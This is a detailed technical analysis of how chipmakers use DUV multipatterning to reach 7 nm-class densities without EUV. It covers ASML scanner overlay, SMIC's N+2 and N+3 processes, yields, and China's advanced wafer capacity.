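Self-aligned double patterning, or SADP, needs only one exposure to double the number of lines. To get from an 80 nm pitch to 40 nm, the steps are:

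1. The scanner prints lines 80 nm apart. An etcher copies them into a temporary film and trims them to a width of 20 nm. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats everything with an even film 20 nm thick, including the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them.
3. An etcher cuts straight down and stops once it has cleared the tops and the floor. The film on the sides survives, because it is much deeper from top to bottom. These upright remnants are called spacers.
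4. A selective etch removes the mandrels and leaves the spacers standing.
5. A last etch copies the spacers into the material below.

Each mandrel leaves two spacers, so there are now lines 20 nm wide every 40 nm.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning, or SAQP, does this twice. For example, the fins of TSMC's 7 nm process are 6 nm wide and have a pitch of 30 nm. In an idealised version of the process, the fab prints lines every 120 nm and trims them to 36 nm as it etches them into the first temporary film. It adds a film 24 nm thick, etches it back and removes the mandrels, which leaves lines 24 nm wide every 60 nm. It then etches this pattern into a second temporary film below, where the new lines serve as mandrels for a film 6 nm thick. After the fab etches that film back and removes the second mandrels, it has lines 6 nm wide every 30 nm, which it can etch into the silicon.

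The scanner never had to print a pitch below 120 nm. At that pitch, an immersion scanner works at a k1 of 0.42, which is undemanding, and a good dry scanner could nearly print it too. Fabs still have good reasons to prefer immersion, because it gives more even line widths and the later cutting steps often need it.

Deposition and etching make the features finer than the scanner can print. In the example above, the thickness of a film sets the width of the fin. Atomic layer deposition can build a 6 nm film, which is thinner than any line a DUV scanner could print. Each exposure is followed by two spacer films and seven etches. The etches follow a fixed order: one for the first mandrels, one to shape the first spacers, one to remove the mandrels, one to copy the result downward, two more for the second round and one into the silicon. An ordinary layer needs one exposure and one main etch. The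 process also needs more wet cleaning, because residue left on a mandrel or spacer can turn into a defect in several lines.

For decades, fabs have made spacers on the sides of transistor gates to keep implanted atoms a set distance from the channel. A 28 nm fab does this routinely, using the same general kinds of deposition and etch tools as SAQP. SAQP needs better versions of these tools, and more of them, but not a new class of machine. A rule based only on the smallest line a scanner can print would miss almost all of this deposition and etch capability.

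### Cutting the lines

SADP and SAQP make long parallel lines, which fabs must cut into the shorter lengths a circuit needs. They must also remove the ends of the lines, because the film wraps around each mandrel and each pair of spacers starts as a closed loop. Fabs do both with cut masks, which require further exposures. The scanner opens small windows in the resist where a line should end, and an etcher removes the piece underneath. Copper wiring starts as trenches, so for wiring the fab may instead use a block mask, which covers places that should have no trench.

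Intel was already using a second mask to cut lines at its 45 nm node, and TSMC did the same at 28 nm, because a scanner rounds the ends of lines and makes the gaps between them too long. At finer pitches, the cuts become more numerous and conflict with one another.

The same resolution limit applies to windows in the resist as to lines. If neighbouring wires 40 nm apart need to end at the same point, their windows are too close to print separately. The designer can merge them into one larger window or move one along its wire, which leaves a useless stub. Otherwise the fab has to add a second cut mask. A wiring layer at a 40 nm pitch can therefore take two or three masks, even though SADP defines its lines with one.

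A cut must also remove its own line without touching the next. If wires and gaps are both 20 nm wide, a window that reaches to the middle of the gap on each side has 10 nm to spare in either direction. At a 28 nm pitch, the margin is 7 nm. The combined errors in the window's size and position and in the lines themselves must stay within that margin. Some fabs widen it by alternating lines of two materials, each removed by an etch that leaves the other intact, so a window can overlap a neighbouring line without damaging it.

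These methods restrict what a designer can draw. Lines on one layer have to run in one direction, at a fixed pitch and in only a few widths. To turn a corner, a wire has to pass through a vertical connection (a via) to another layer whose lines run crosswise, which takes up space and adds resistance. LELE allows bends in principle, but a scanner working close to its limit rounds off the corners, so designers avoid bends with LELE too.

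SMIC's N+3 process trades simplicity for density. Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a pitch of 38 nm in the second-lowest wiring layer, or three wires for every two gates. TSMC's N6 has one wire per gate at that level. The extra wires give SMIC's designers more routes within each small circuit, but the wires and gates line up only every 114 nm, which complicates layout and patterning.

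### Which layers need which method

A single immersion exposure works down to a pitch of about 76–80 nm. SADP halves that to 38–40 nm, and SAQP can in principle reach 19–20 nm. With these limits, the pitches of TSMC's two processes sort themselves as follows:

| Layer | Pitch at 7 nm | DUV method | Pitch at 5 nm | Method without EUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30 nm | SAQP from 120 nm | 28 nm | SAQP from 112 nm |
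| Gates | 57 nm | SADP from 114 nm | 51 nm | SADP from 102 nm |
| Closest wires | 40 nm | SADP from 80 nm, or LELE | 28 nm | SAQP from 112 nm |

Moving from 7 nm to 5 nm mainly changes how the wiring is printed. At both nodes, fins need SAQP and gates need SADP. The closest wires at 5 nm have a 28 nm pitch, which SADP can't produce because it would have to start from an exposure at a 56 nm pitch, and no immersion scanner can print that. TSMC used EUV at 5 nm, although a 28 nm pitch is also hard to print with a single EUV exposure.

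Because contact holes and vias are small isolated openings, a fab usually prints them with two or more masks. If two holes on the same mask must be at least about 80 nm apart, a row with a hole on every wire needs two masks at a 40 nm pitch and three at 28 nm. Designers reduce the number of masks by forbidding some combinations of holes. Fabs can also print one larger opening across several trenches and let the trench edges define the sides of each hole.

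The coarser wiring layers further up need only one exposure. In TSMC's 7 nm process, the finest of them have a pitch of 76 nm, which is the limit ASML gives for one exposure with two-sided lighting.

N+3 falls between the two columns of the table. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC makes its fins from a 128 nm pattern, which SAQP turns into a grid of about 32 nm. Taken alone, the fins in the processor cores were also consistent with a more unusual scheme, so they compared them with the more complicated fin pattern in the chip's memory cells, which should share the same grid. The most closely spaced wires, with a pitch of 32.5 nm, also appear to be made with SAQP. The next two wiring layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm and are consistent with SADP.

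The layer above those has a pitch of 44 nm, still too fine for one exposure. The next three layers have a pitch of 80–82 nm, followed by four at 128 nm, one at 148 nm and two very coarse layers at the top. By the resolution formula, these ten of the fourteen wiring layers need only one exposure each. But SMIC has little room left to shrink the fine layers. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a denser successor would need a pitch of about 35 nm in the third wiring layer, which would require SAQP instead of SADP. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, says this approach leads to larger chips, lower yields and longer production times.

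### Overlay and edge placement

Overlay is a scanner's error in aligning one pattern to another. Bart Paarhuis of ASML, in a talk reported by Raaijmakers (2021), explained that this error can worsen a chip's performance even when nothing breaks. If two features that should touch are slightly out of line, the contact between them is smaller, so resistance rises and the chip runs slower and uses more energy.

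With LELE, overlay also affects the spacing of lines within a single layer. Suppose both masks align to marks in an earlier layer, and each can be off by up to 2.4 nm. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2.4² + 2.4²) = 3.4 nm

Tools accurate to 1.5 nm give a combined error of 2.1 nm, compared with 3.4 nm for tools accurate to 2.4 nm. US export rules also use both 1.5 and 2.4 nm as limits. For wires with 20 nm gaps, a 3.4 nm error narrows the gap on one side to 16.6 nm and widens the other to 23.4 nm. At a 28 nm pitch the gap is only 14 nm, so the same error would remove almost a quarter of it, while a 2.1 nm error would remove 15%. A fab can reduce the error by aligning the second mask directly to the first, so that only one alignment error counts, but other layers may then line up less well.

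Ultimately, the edges of each feature must be in the right place. Edge placement error is the distance between an edge's intended and actual position, and it includes errors in width as well as overlay. If the wires in the LELE example can also be 2 nm too wide, each edge can move outward by 1 nm. The combined error in the gap is then √(3.4² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.7 nm, if the errors are independent. In the worst case, they add up to 5.4 nm.

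Engineers call SADP and SAQP self-aligned because neighbouring lines come from the same exposure, which avoids overlay errors between them. The gaps between lines can still be uneven, a problem called pitch walking. If the mandrels in the SADP example come out 22 nm wide instead of 20 nm, the gaps between the finished lines alternate between 22 and 18 nm. In SAQP, each of the two films can add its own error. Ahmad and Wagner saw widths alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nm in N+3's closest wires, and they took this as one sign of SAQP.

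Even perfectly uniform lines need cuts and vias in the right places, so accurate alignment is still necessary. Alignment is harder in DUV production than in EUV production because more exposures have to line up.

*ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* (Shilov, 2018) gives ASML's design targets. At the 7 nm node, overlay error on finished product wafers must stay within 3.5 nm, and the scanner may contribute up to 2.5 nm. At 5 nm, the limits are 2.4 nm and 1.9 nm. If the errors combine as in the formula above, sources other than the scanner may contribute nearly 2.5 nm at 7 nm but under 1.5 nm at 5 nm. These errors come largely from deposition, etching, polishing and heating, which stretch and bend the wafer between exposures. A fab moving from 7 nm to 5 nm would therefore have to tighten the rest of its process even more than its scanners.

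### ASML's immersion scanners compared

ASML publishes two main kinds of overlay figure. The single-machine figure measures how well a scanner repeats itself under favourable conditions. In the test that Raaijmakers describes, the scanner prints 49 marks in each exposure field, prints a second layer, and compares the positions of the two layers. Each scanner has two tables, or chucks, so that it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. The wafer stays on the same chuck for both layers of the test, which cancels some of the chuck's own flaws. The matched-machine figure, which is always worse, measures alignment to a common reference and matters when a wafer goes through different scanners.

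| Model | Single-machine overlay | Matched-machine overlay | Wafers per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1950i | 3 nm | – | 175 | Raaijmakers |
| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm | 4.5 nm | – | ASML |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm | 275 | ASML |
| NXT:1980Fi | – | 2.5 nm | 330 | ASML |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | – | 275 | Raaijmakers |
| NXT:2050i | 1 nm | – | 295 | Raaijmakers |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm | – | ASML |

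The table has no column for resolution because resolution hardly varies among these machines. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* and *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* both list an NA of 1.35 and the same resolution limits of 40 and 38 nm as the page for the 1980Di. Buyers of the newer machines pay for alignment and speed. From the 1950i, released in 2010, to the 2050i, single-machine overlay error fell by two-thirds and throughput rose by 69%. The latest gains are smaller. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* lists an improvement of up to 10% in single-machine overlay.

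The NXT:1970Ci ranks between the 1965Ci and the 1980Di. ASML (2015) announced that the 1980Di processes 275 wafers an hour, 10% more than before, which implies about 250 for its predecessor. It also reported a demonstrated overlay of 1.2 nm, better than the 1.6 nm specified on the product page. A good 1980Di can therefore achieve better overlay than the 1.4 nm that Raaijmakers gives for the 2000i, so the two families overlap in performance. Both now need a Dutch export licence, as does the 1970i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

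According to Shilov, the 1980-series meets ASML's scanner target for the 7 nm node, and the 2000i meets the one for 5 nm. The 1980Di's matched-machine figure of 2.5 nm misses the 5 nm target of 1.9 nm, but its single-machine figure of 1.6 nm meets it. A fab could therefore try to send each wafer back to the same scanner and the same chuck for every critical layer. This reduces output because wafers have to wait for their chuck, and *A new development algorithm to optimize scanner alignment sampling for cross-chuck overlay* (2022) cites that loss as a reason to improve alignment between chucks instead. ASML also set its targets assuming that fabs would mix DUV with EUV. A fab using only DUV would have more exposures to align at 5 nm, so meeting the scanner target would not be enough by itself.

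Throughput figures are for a single pass of each wafer through the scanner. ASML's best result for the 2000i is 4,600 wafers in a day, or about 190 an hour, compared with the 275 in the table. At that daily rate, if a layer needed one exposure for its lines and three for cuts, the scanner would finish 1,150 layers a day.

Dry scanners remain useful for the coarser layers, and using them there keeps an advanced fab's immersion scanners free for the finer ones. Some dry scanners also align quite well. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1470* describes a dry 193 nm machine with overlay on product wafers of better than 4.5 nm and a throughput of over 300 wafers an hour. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:870* describes a dry 248 nm model with a matched-machine overlay of 7.5 nm.

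### Upgrades and better measurement

A scanner's model name is only a rough guide to what it can do after some years in a fab, because chipmakers can upgrade scanners they already own. In 2015 ASML said that engineers could upgrade every 1970Ci on site to 1980Di performance, and it offered upgrades for earlier NXT models too. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Announces Holistic Lithography Product Suite for The 7/5 Nanometer Node* reported that chipmakers could get some of the 2000i's main hardware as field upgrades before ASML had shipped a complete machine.

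Upgrades can reduce overlay error because much of it comes from parts around the lens. The stage that carries the wafer vibrates as it accelerates hard. On the 2050i, a stiffer stage with built-in damping cut the resulting errors by more than half. Heat distorts the wafer and mask, so the 2050i brings them to the right temperature before exposure.

Better measurement can recover accuracy without changes to the optics. Before each exposure, the scanner locates alignment marks on the wafer to measure how far the wafer has stretched or warped, then adjusts the exposure to fit. The 2000i could measure 28 marks per wafer at 275 wafers an hour. ASML sped up the measurement on the 2050i so that it could measure 55 marks at 295 wafers an hour, which shows the wafer's shape in more detail.

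Software can also correct errors that repeat predictably. ASML's engineers noticed errors that reversed depending on whether the scanner was moving up or down the wafer. They traced them to the pellicle, a film about 300 nm thick that keeps dust off the mask and bends in the air as the mask moves. The bending shifted the image by 0.5–1 nm. A model of the mask's movement now predicts the shift to within 0.1–0.2 nm, and the scanner compensates for it.

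A fab can do the same with errors from its own process. After each exposure, it measures the overlay on a sample of wafers and uses the results to correct later exposures. For example, if the total error is 4 nm, of which 3.5 nm repeats from wafer to wafer, the random part is √(4² − 3.5²), or about 1.9 nm. Removing 80% of the repeating part reduces the total to about 2.1 nm without any improvement to the scanner. ASML sells metrology machines for this purpose, including the YieldStar 375F, which the news site CDRinfo covered alongside the 2000i. If the fab finds a bad exposure before etching, it can also strip the resist and print the layer again, which takes more scanner time but saves the wafer.

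Chinese fabs have been upgrading their scanners without ASML. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes SMIC and other manufacturers fitting wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems obtained through secondary markets, some from dismantled machines outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts because export rules let ASML maintain these scanners but limit how much it can improve them. The new parts do not change the wavelength or the NA, but they improve overlay by reducing vibration and drift. Even a small improvement in overlay matters in multipatterning because it applies to every exposure.

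## What DUV-only production has achieved and what it costs

### TSMC and Intel

TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study of Huawei's return to advanced phones. Late that year, only Apple and Huawei were selling phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the processors for both. Huawei alone sold 240 million phones in 2019, although many contained older chips.

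Only the fins in this process needed SAQP. The DUV version worked well enough to sell. TSMC then introduced EUV in a variant called N7+, whose only customer was Huawei, according to Ahmad and Wagner. CSIS says EUV allows faster, more reliable production at larger scale, which makes a chipmaker more competitive.

Intel had a much harder time with the same kind of scanner. Its 10 nm process belongs to the same generation as TSMC's 7 nm, despite the name, and is slightly denser. Intel had planned to start production around 2016 but did not ship PC processors in large numbers until 2019. The company had tried to raise transistor density to about 2.7 times that of its 14 nm process in one step. That took a gate pitch of 54 nm and a wire pitch of 36 nm. The wire pitch was just below what SADP can reach, so the closest wires needed SAQP.

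Intel blamed much of the delay on multipatterning, but it had also changed the metal in its finest wires and moved the gate contacts, so patterning alone doesn't explain the delay. Intel eventually fixed the process, renamed it Intel 7 and used it for most of its PC and server processors for several years. DUV-only production at this density can run at very high volume, but even an experienced chipmaker may need years to reach that volume.

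### SMIC's 7 nm processes

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier, according to CSIS. These first chips were for mining cryptocurrency, and SMIC made them with a process called N+1. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense blocks of SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor. CSIS argues that SMIC already had the equipment for more complex 7 nm chips in 2021 and mainly lacked experience using it.

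The phone processor came in August 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC had made the phone's chip, the Kirin 9000S, with N+2, a second version of the process that it had been developing since at least early 2020. SMIC did much of that work before the United States introduced its broad controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022.

Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of N+2 with its successor implies a gate pitch of 63 nm and a closest wire pitch of 40 nm. Their measurements also allow a rough estimate of N+2's density. The basic circuits are 252 nm tall in N+2 and 228 nm tall in N+3, which has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. If the circuits in both processes are the same number of gate pitches wide, the density of N+2 is:

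113.4 × (228 × 57) ÷ (252 × 63) = about 93 million per square millimetre

TSMC's first 7 nm process has about 91 million. SMIC had therefore roughly matched it, about five years later.

Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chip. Analysts with ties to its suppliers reported a target of 60 million for 2024, most or all with chips from SMIC. These forecasts amount to tens of millions of processors, far more than a demonstration run. Huawei used N+2 for two more phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020.

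N+3 followed in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 phones. In a 2026 teardown, Ahmad and Wagner compared it with a budget phone chip made on TSMC's N6, which uses some EUV. N+3 is about 5% denser than N6, which has 107.7 million transistors per square millimetre. To reach that density, SMIC needed harder patterning than N6, where double patterning is enough for the closest wires. Unlike N6, N+3 also has gate contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, which saves height in each circuit.

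The fins in N+3 are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times in N6. These ratios come from a few cuts through the chip, so the difference between them is more reliable than either number.

The teardown also shows signs that the chip was hard to make. The trenches for the most closely spaced wires narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. Some narrowing is deliberate because it helps copper fill the trench, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute the amount seen here to the trenches' tight pitch and depth.

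The greater density has not made Huawei's phone chip competitive. Each of the processor's mid-sized cores takes up about 22% less area than its counterpart in the Kirin 9020, mostly because of the new process. But Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 W, compared with 4.5 W for Huawei's. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

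| Process | First volume production | Gate pitch | Closest wire pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 7 nm | 2018 | 57 nm | 40 nm | 91 |
| Intel 10 nm | 2019 | 54 nm | 36 nm | 101 |
| SMIC N+2 | 2023 | 63 nm | 40 nm | 93 (estimate) |
| SMIC N+3 | 2025 | 57 nm | 32.5 nm | 113 |
| TSMC 5 nm, with EUV | 2020 | 51 nm | 28 nm | 138 |

### Has SMIC moved beyond 7 nm?

McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a congressional subcommittee in November 2025 that China still could not produce logic chips better than 7 nm at scale (*Protecting the Foundation*). He doubted that China could make 5 nm chips without EUV and advanced American etching and deposition tools, and expected very low yields if it did.

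Huawei launched the Mate 80 within days of that testimony, and N+3 is now in mass production. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that SMIC also uses N+3 for the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026. The process is about 25% denser than TSMC's first 7 nm process and about 18% less dense than TSMC's 5 nm. McGuire's statement still holds if "better than 7 nm" means matching other companies' 5 nm processes, but not if it means beating the original 7 nm process.

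TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, a more detailed follow-up to its first teardown, still places N+3 in the 7 nm class. Huawei seems to see a similar limit. *绝境突围的麒麟芯片* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, quotes He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, as writing that shrinking beyond 7 nm requires EUV, which Huawei cannot get.

Huawei has responded by stacking circuits. It launched the Mate 90 in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) describes the phone as relying on a redesigned chip architecture to offset US restrictions. Its processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, splits some logic between two layers of silicon bonded face to face. Huawei gives a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro.

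Neither number is comparable with those in the table. Huawei divides the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one layer. Even its figure for the unstacked 2025 chip is 37% higher than the density Ahmad and Wagner calculated for N+3 with the standard formula. Stacking puts more transistors in a package, but it does not help SMIC print smaller ones, and it uses more silicon for each chip.

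SMIC may still reach 5 nm density with DUV. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible next process, N+4, with circuits 198 nm tall and a gate pitch of 54 nm. Its density would be 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, almost exactly that of TSMC's 5 nm process. They consider each change plausible but expect combining them to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, because more wiring layers would need SAQP. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 in an AI chip due in late 2028, whereas TSMC began making 5 nm chips in 2020.

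### What the extra steps cost

DUV-only production takes more scanner time. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in April 2026 that Chinese fabs use immersion scanners for 1.5 to 2 times as many hours per wafer as TSMC, which also has EUV. According to the institute, a modern 7 nm chip requires more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple the exposures for about a dozen critical layers.

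Each extra exposure also needs its own mask, and the masks work for only one chip design. Multipatterning therefore raises the cost per chip most for small orders. A company that wants 50,000 AI processors has to spread the cost of the masks over far fewer chips than a phone maker that wants tens of millions.

Every exposure also brings more work for the track, etchers, cleaners and measuring machines. SAQP adds the most, because of its many etches.

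Additional masks also lengthen production. Fabs commonly allow one to one and a half days for each mask layer, including the time a wafer spends waiting between machines, so 20 additional masks add 20 to 30 days. The fab has to pay for more unfinished wafers, and yield improves more slowly because engineers wait several more weeks to see whether a change made near the start of the process has worked.

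Extra steps also give each chip more chances to fail. If every step leaves the same fraction of chips intact, and failures are independent, the fraction that survives is:

surviving fraction = (fraction that survives each step)^(number of steps)

If a process adds 40 steps and each has a yield of 99.9%, 96% of the chips survive those steps. At 99% per step, only 67% do. To keep 90%, the fab needs an average yield of 99.74% per step. An error rate that hardly matters in a single step can therefore determine whether a long process is profitable.

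Real failures don't follow this arithmetic exactly. One bad exposure can ruin every chip on a wafer, though reprinting the layer in time can save them. But the arithmetic explains why two fabs with the same scanners can get very different results, and why SMIC could improve its output through practice without buying new machines.

### Reported yields and prices

Published figures for SMIC vary widely, and none comes from the company. The American Enterprise Institute puts the cost of SMIC's 5 nm process at 40–50% above that of TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. It cites a March 2025 report on the hardware news site TechPowerUp, published before anyone could take apart an N+3 chip. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a press report copied to a forum, gives an expected yield of about 30% and a likely price 50% above TSMC's.

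These projections are second-hand and mix cost with price. SMIC could charge more because its wafers cost more to make or because its customers have no other supplier. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) gives some support for the second reason, reporting that SMIC was raising prices in August 2026 while using 93.7% of its capacity.

There is less doubt that yields are lower with DUV alone. 3DTested quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, as expecting "significant yield challenges" for N+3, mainly because of its closely spaced wires. The House Select Committee on the CCP also found that Chinese production of advanced chips with older immersion scanners appeared to have much lower efficiency and yield, but neither the committee nor Krishnamurthy gave a percentage.

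A percentage would mean little without the size of the chip. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × chip area in mm²)

In a worked example, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone processor, which corresponds to about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. The table applies the same defect density to the dies in two Huawei AI chips, each of which contains two large logic dies. The number of dies per wafer is a geometric estimate that allows for waste at the edge.

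| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |

Reports of 20% and 70% yield could therefore both be true of the same process, if the first refers to a large AI die and the second to a phone chip. A 30% yield on phone chips would be much worse for SMIC, because only about 3% of the Ascend 950 dies would then work.

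By the same arithmetic, a wafer would give 25 pairs of good dies for Huawei's Ascend 950 but only 7 pairs for the 910C, whose dies are larger. Epoch AI considers yield the likely reason Huawei made the dies smaller, because TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

Yield can affect the cost of a working die more than the wafer price does. If a SMIC wafer cost 50% more than a TSMC wafer and 35% of its dies worked instead of 70%, each good die would cost three times as much. Huawei might accept that cost for chips it can't buy elsewhere, but TSMC's customers would have no reason to.

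### How many wafers China's scanners could process

China bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire. The American Enterprise Institute gets the same number by taking 70% of the 129 immersion systems that ASML shipped worldwide that year. That percentage matches data that toolmakers gave the House Select Committee on the CCP. McGuire cites the same data, so the two counts are not independent. According to the committee's figures, China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

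In 2024, China's orders for ASML's best immersion models, the NXT:2050i and 2100i, fell to zero after the Netherlands restricted their export, while its orders for the 1980-series, which can still make 7 nm chips, nearly tripled. The American Enterprise Institute values the 90 machines at $5–7 billion and estimates that China has several hundred immersion scanners in total.

It also estimates that the 90 machines bought in 2024 could support "several million" 7 nm wafers. The following formula gives a way to check this:

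wafers per year = scanners × wafers per hour × 8,760 × utilisation ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

A 1980-series scanner processes 275 to 330 wafers an hour, depending on the model. At the lower rate, a machine running all 8,760 hours of a year could make at most 2.4 million passes, or 217 million for all 90 machines.

No fab reaches that. ASML's record of 4,600 wafers in a day on the NXT:2000i, which has the same rated speed, is 70% of the theoretical maximum. A yearly average would be lower than a record day, so 70% is a high estimate of utilisation. It gives about 152 million passes a year.

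The number of immersion exposures per wafer is the weakest input. A rough count is possible from the patterning methods and the pitches in N+3, if the coarser layers go to dry scanners:

| Part of the chip | Estimated immersion exposures |
|---|---|
| Fins, with cuts | 3–4 |
| Gates, with cuts | 2–3 |
| Contacts to the transistors | 4–6 |
| Four finest wiring layers, with cuts | 9–13 |
| Vias between the finest layers | 8–12 |
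| Next three wiring layers, with vias | 6 |
| Total | 32–44 |

About 40 is therefore a reasonable central value, but a fab that uses immersion more widely would need more. The American Enterprise Institute's figure of 80 lithography steps is a cautious alternative. If that figure does not include repeated exposures, exposing a dozen layers two or four times each brings the total to between 92 and 116, although many of these exposures would not need immersion.

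| Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers per year from 90 scanners |
|---|---|
| 30 | 5.1 million |
| 40 | 3.8 million |
| 50 | 3.0 million |
| 80 | 1.9 million |
| 116 | 1.3 million |

"Several million" is therefore a sound calculation of what the scanners could produce if all of them worked on 7 nm chips and no other machine limited their output, but a poor estimate of how many 7 nm wafers China makes.

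### Why actual output is much lower

China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips in early 2026, according to a Nikkei report relayed in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). If that figure is monthly, as the industry's capacity figures normally are, the annual total would be less than 240,000 wafers, about 6% of the central estimate for the scanners bought in 2024 alone.

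Six scanners could handle 240,000 wafers a year at 40 exposures per wafer, but the same output would take about eleven scanners at 80 exposures. A working fab needs more scanners than this because it also runs test wafers, reprints bad layers and sometimes holds a wafer for a particular scanner. Even so, the number of scanners alone cannot explain why output is so low.

China reportedly aims to reach 100,000 wafers within one to two years. If that is also a monthly figure, meeting it would take about 28 scanners at 40 exposures per wafer, or 57 at 80. In theory, China bought enough immersion scanners for this in a single year. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, may add several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

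Chipmakers use many of the scanners for other chips. Fabs need immersion for the finest layers at 28 nm, and Chinese memory makers use it too. McGuire notes that almost 60% of the mature-chip fabs that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 are in China, and he expects the country's share of mature-chip production to rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027. He also thinks the 2024 scanners almost certainly went mainly to China's leading chipmakers, but that doesn't show how each company divides them between mature and advanced lines.

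Moving a scanner to 7 nm work means giving up sales of mature chips, which are in strong demand. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company used an average of 93.5% of its capacity in 2025, according to TrendForce. It expanded its 300 mm capacity by about 50,000 wafers that year. In November 2026, Zhao attributed better-than-expected revenue partly to demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Some of these chips need only dry scanners, but making them still uses cleanroom space, staff and other machines that 7 nm production also needs.

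The other machines may limit output more than the scanners do, because the United States restricts all sales of American tools to China's advanced fabs. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm fab needs. Chinese toolmakers have improved since then, but a fab produces only as much as its most overloaded group of machines allows, so extra scanners don't raise output if the fab has too few etchers.

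Yield losses then reduce the number of usable chips by an amount that depends on what the fab makes. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, 240,000 wafers would give about 77 million phone processors or 6 million pairs of Ascend 950 dies. Huawei has to divide its share of the wafers between the two. Processors for 60 million phones a year would take about 187,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take another 43,000 wafers.

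Together, these come to about 230,000 wafers, close to the most that the Nikkei figure allows. The match is partly luck, since the phone total is an old target and the yield is hypothetical. But the calculation shows that phones can easily use several times as much of SMIC's advanced capacity as AI chips do. Huawei also shares that capacity with other customers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chip companies than their ability to design chips.

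For Huawei's AI chips, memory is an even tighter constraint. Fast AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026, but that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 of them. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and most of the rest are older 910Cs that rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. If Huawei runs out of memory, more good logic dies from SMIC will not give it more finished processors.

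That could change as Chinese memory makers expand. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's Chinese suppliers to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Huawei could also put more logic next to each unit of memory, and SMIC's output of advanced wafers might then become the main limit on Huawei's AI chips.

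## How a mature fab becomes an advanced one

If SMIC's advanced capacity comes to limit Huawei's AI chip production, China can build new advanced lines or convert mature ones. Converting a line saves the time and cost of a new building and reuses many of the fab's machines. But the fab loses much of its output, because a wafer of denser chips needs far more machine time.

### What stays, what changes and what engineers must learn

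A 28 nm fab already has filtered air, a floor that damps vibration, ultrapure water and overhead carriers for 300 mm wafers. IAPS's figures imply that everything except the equipment makes up 20–30% of the cost of a new fab, or $2–6 billion, and a conversion keeps most of it. Water, gas and power supplies may have to grow, since a longer process uses more of each. But a fab that stays with DUV doesn't need the heavy lifting gear and large power supply that EUV scanners require.

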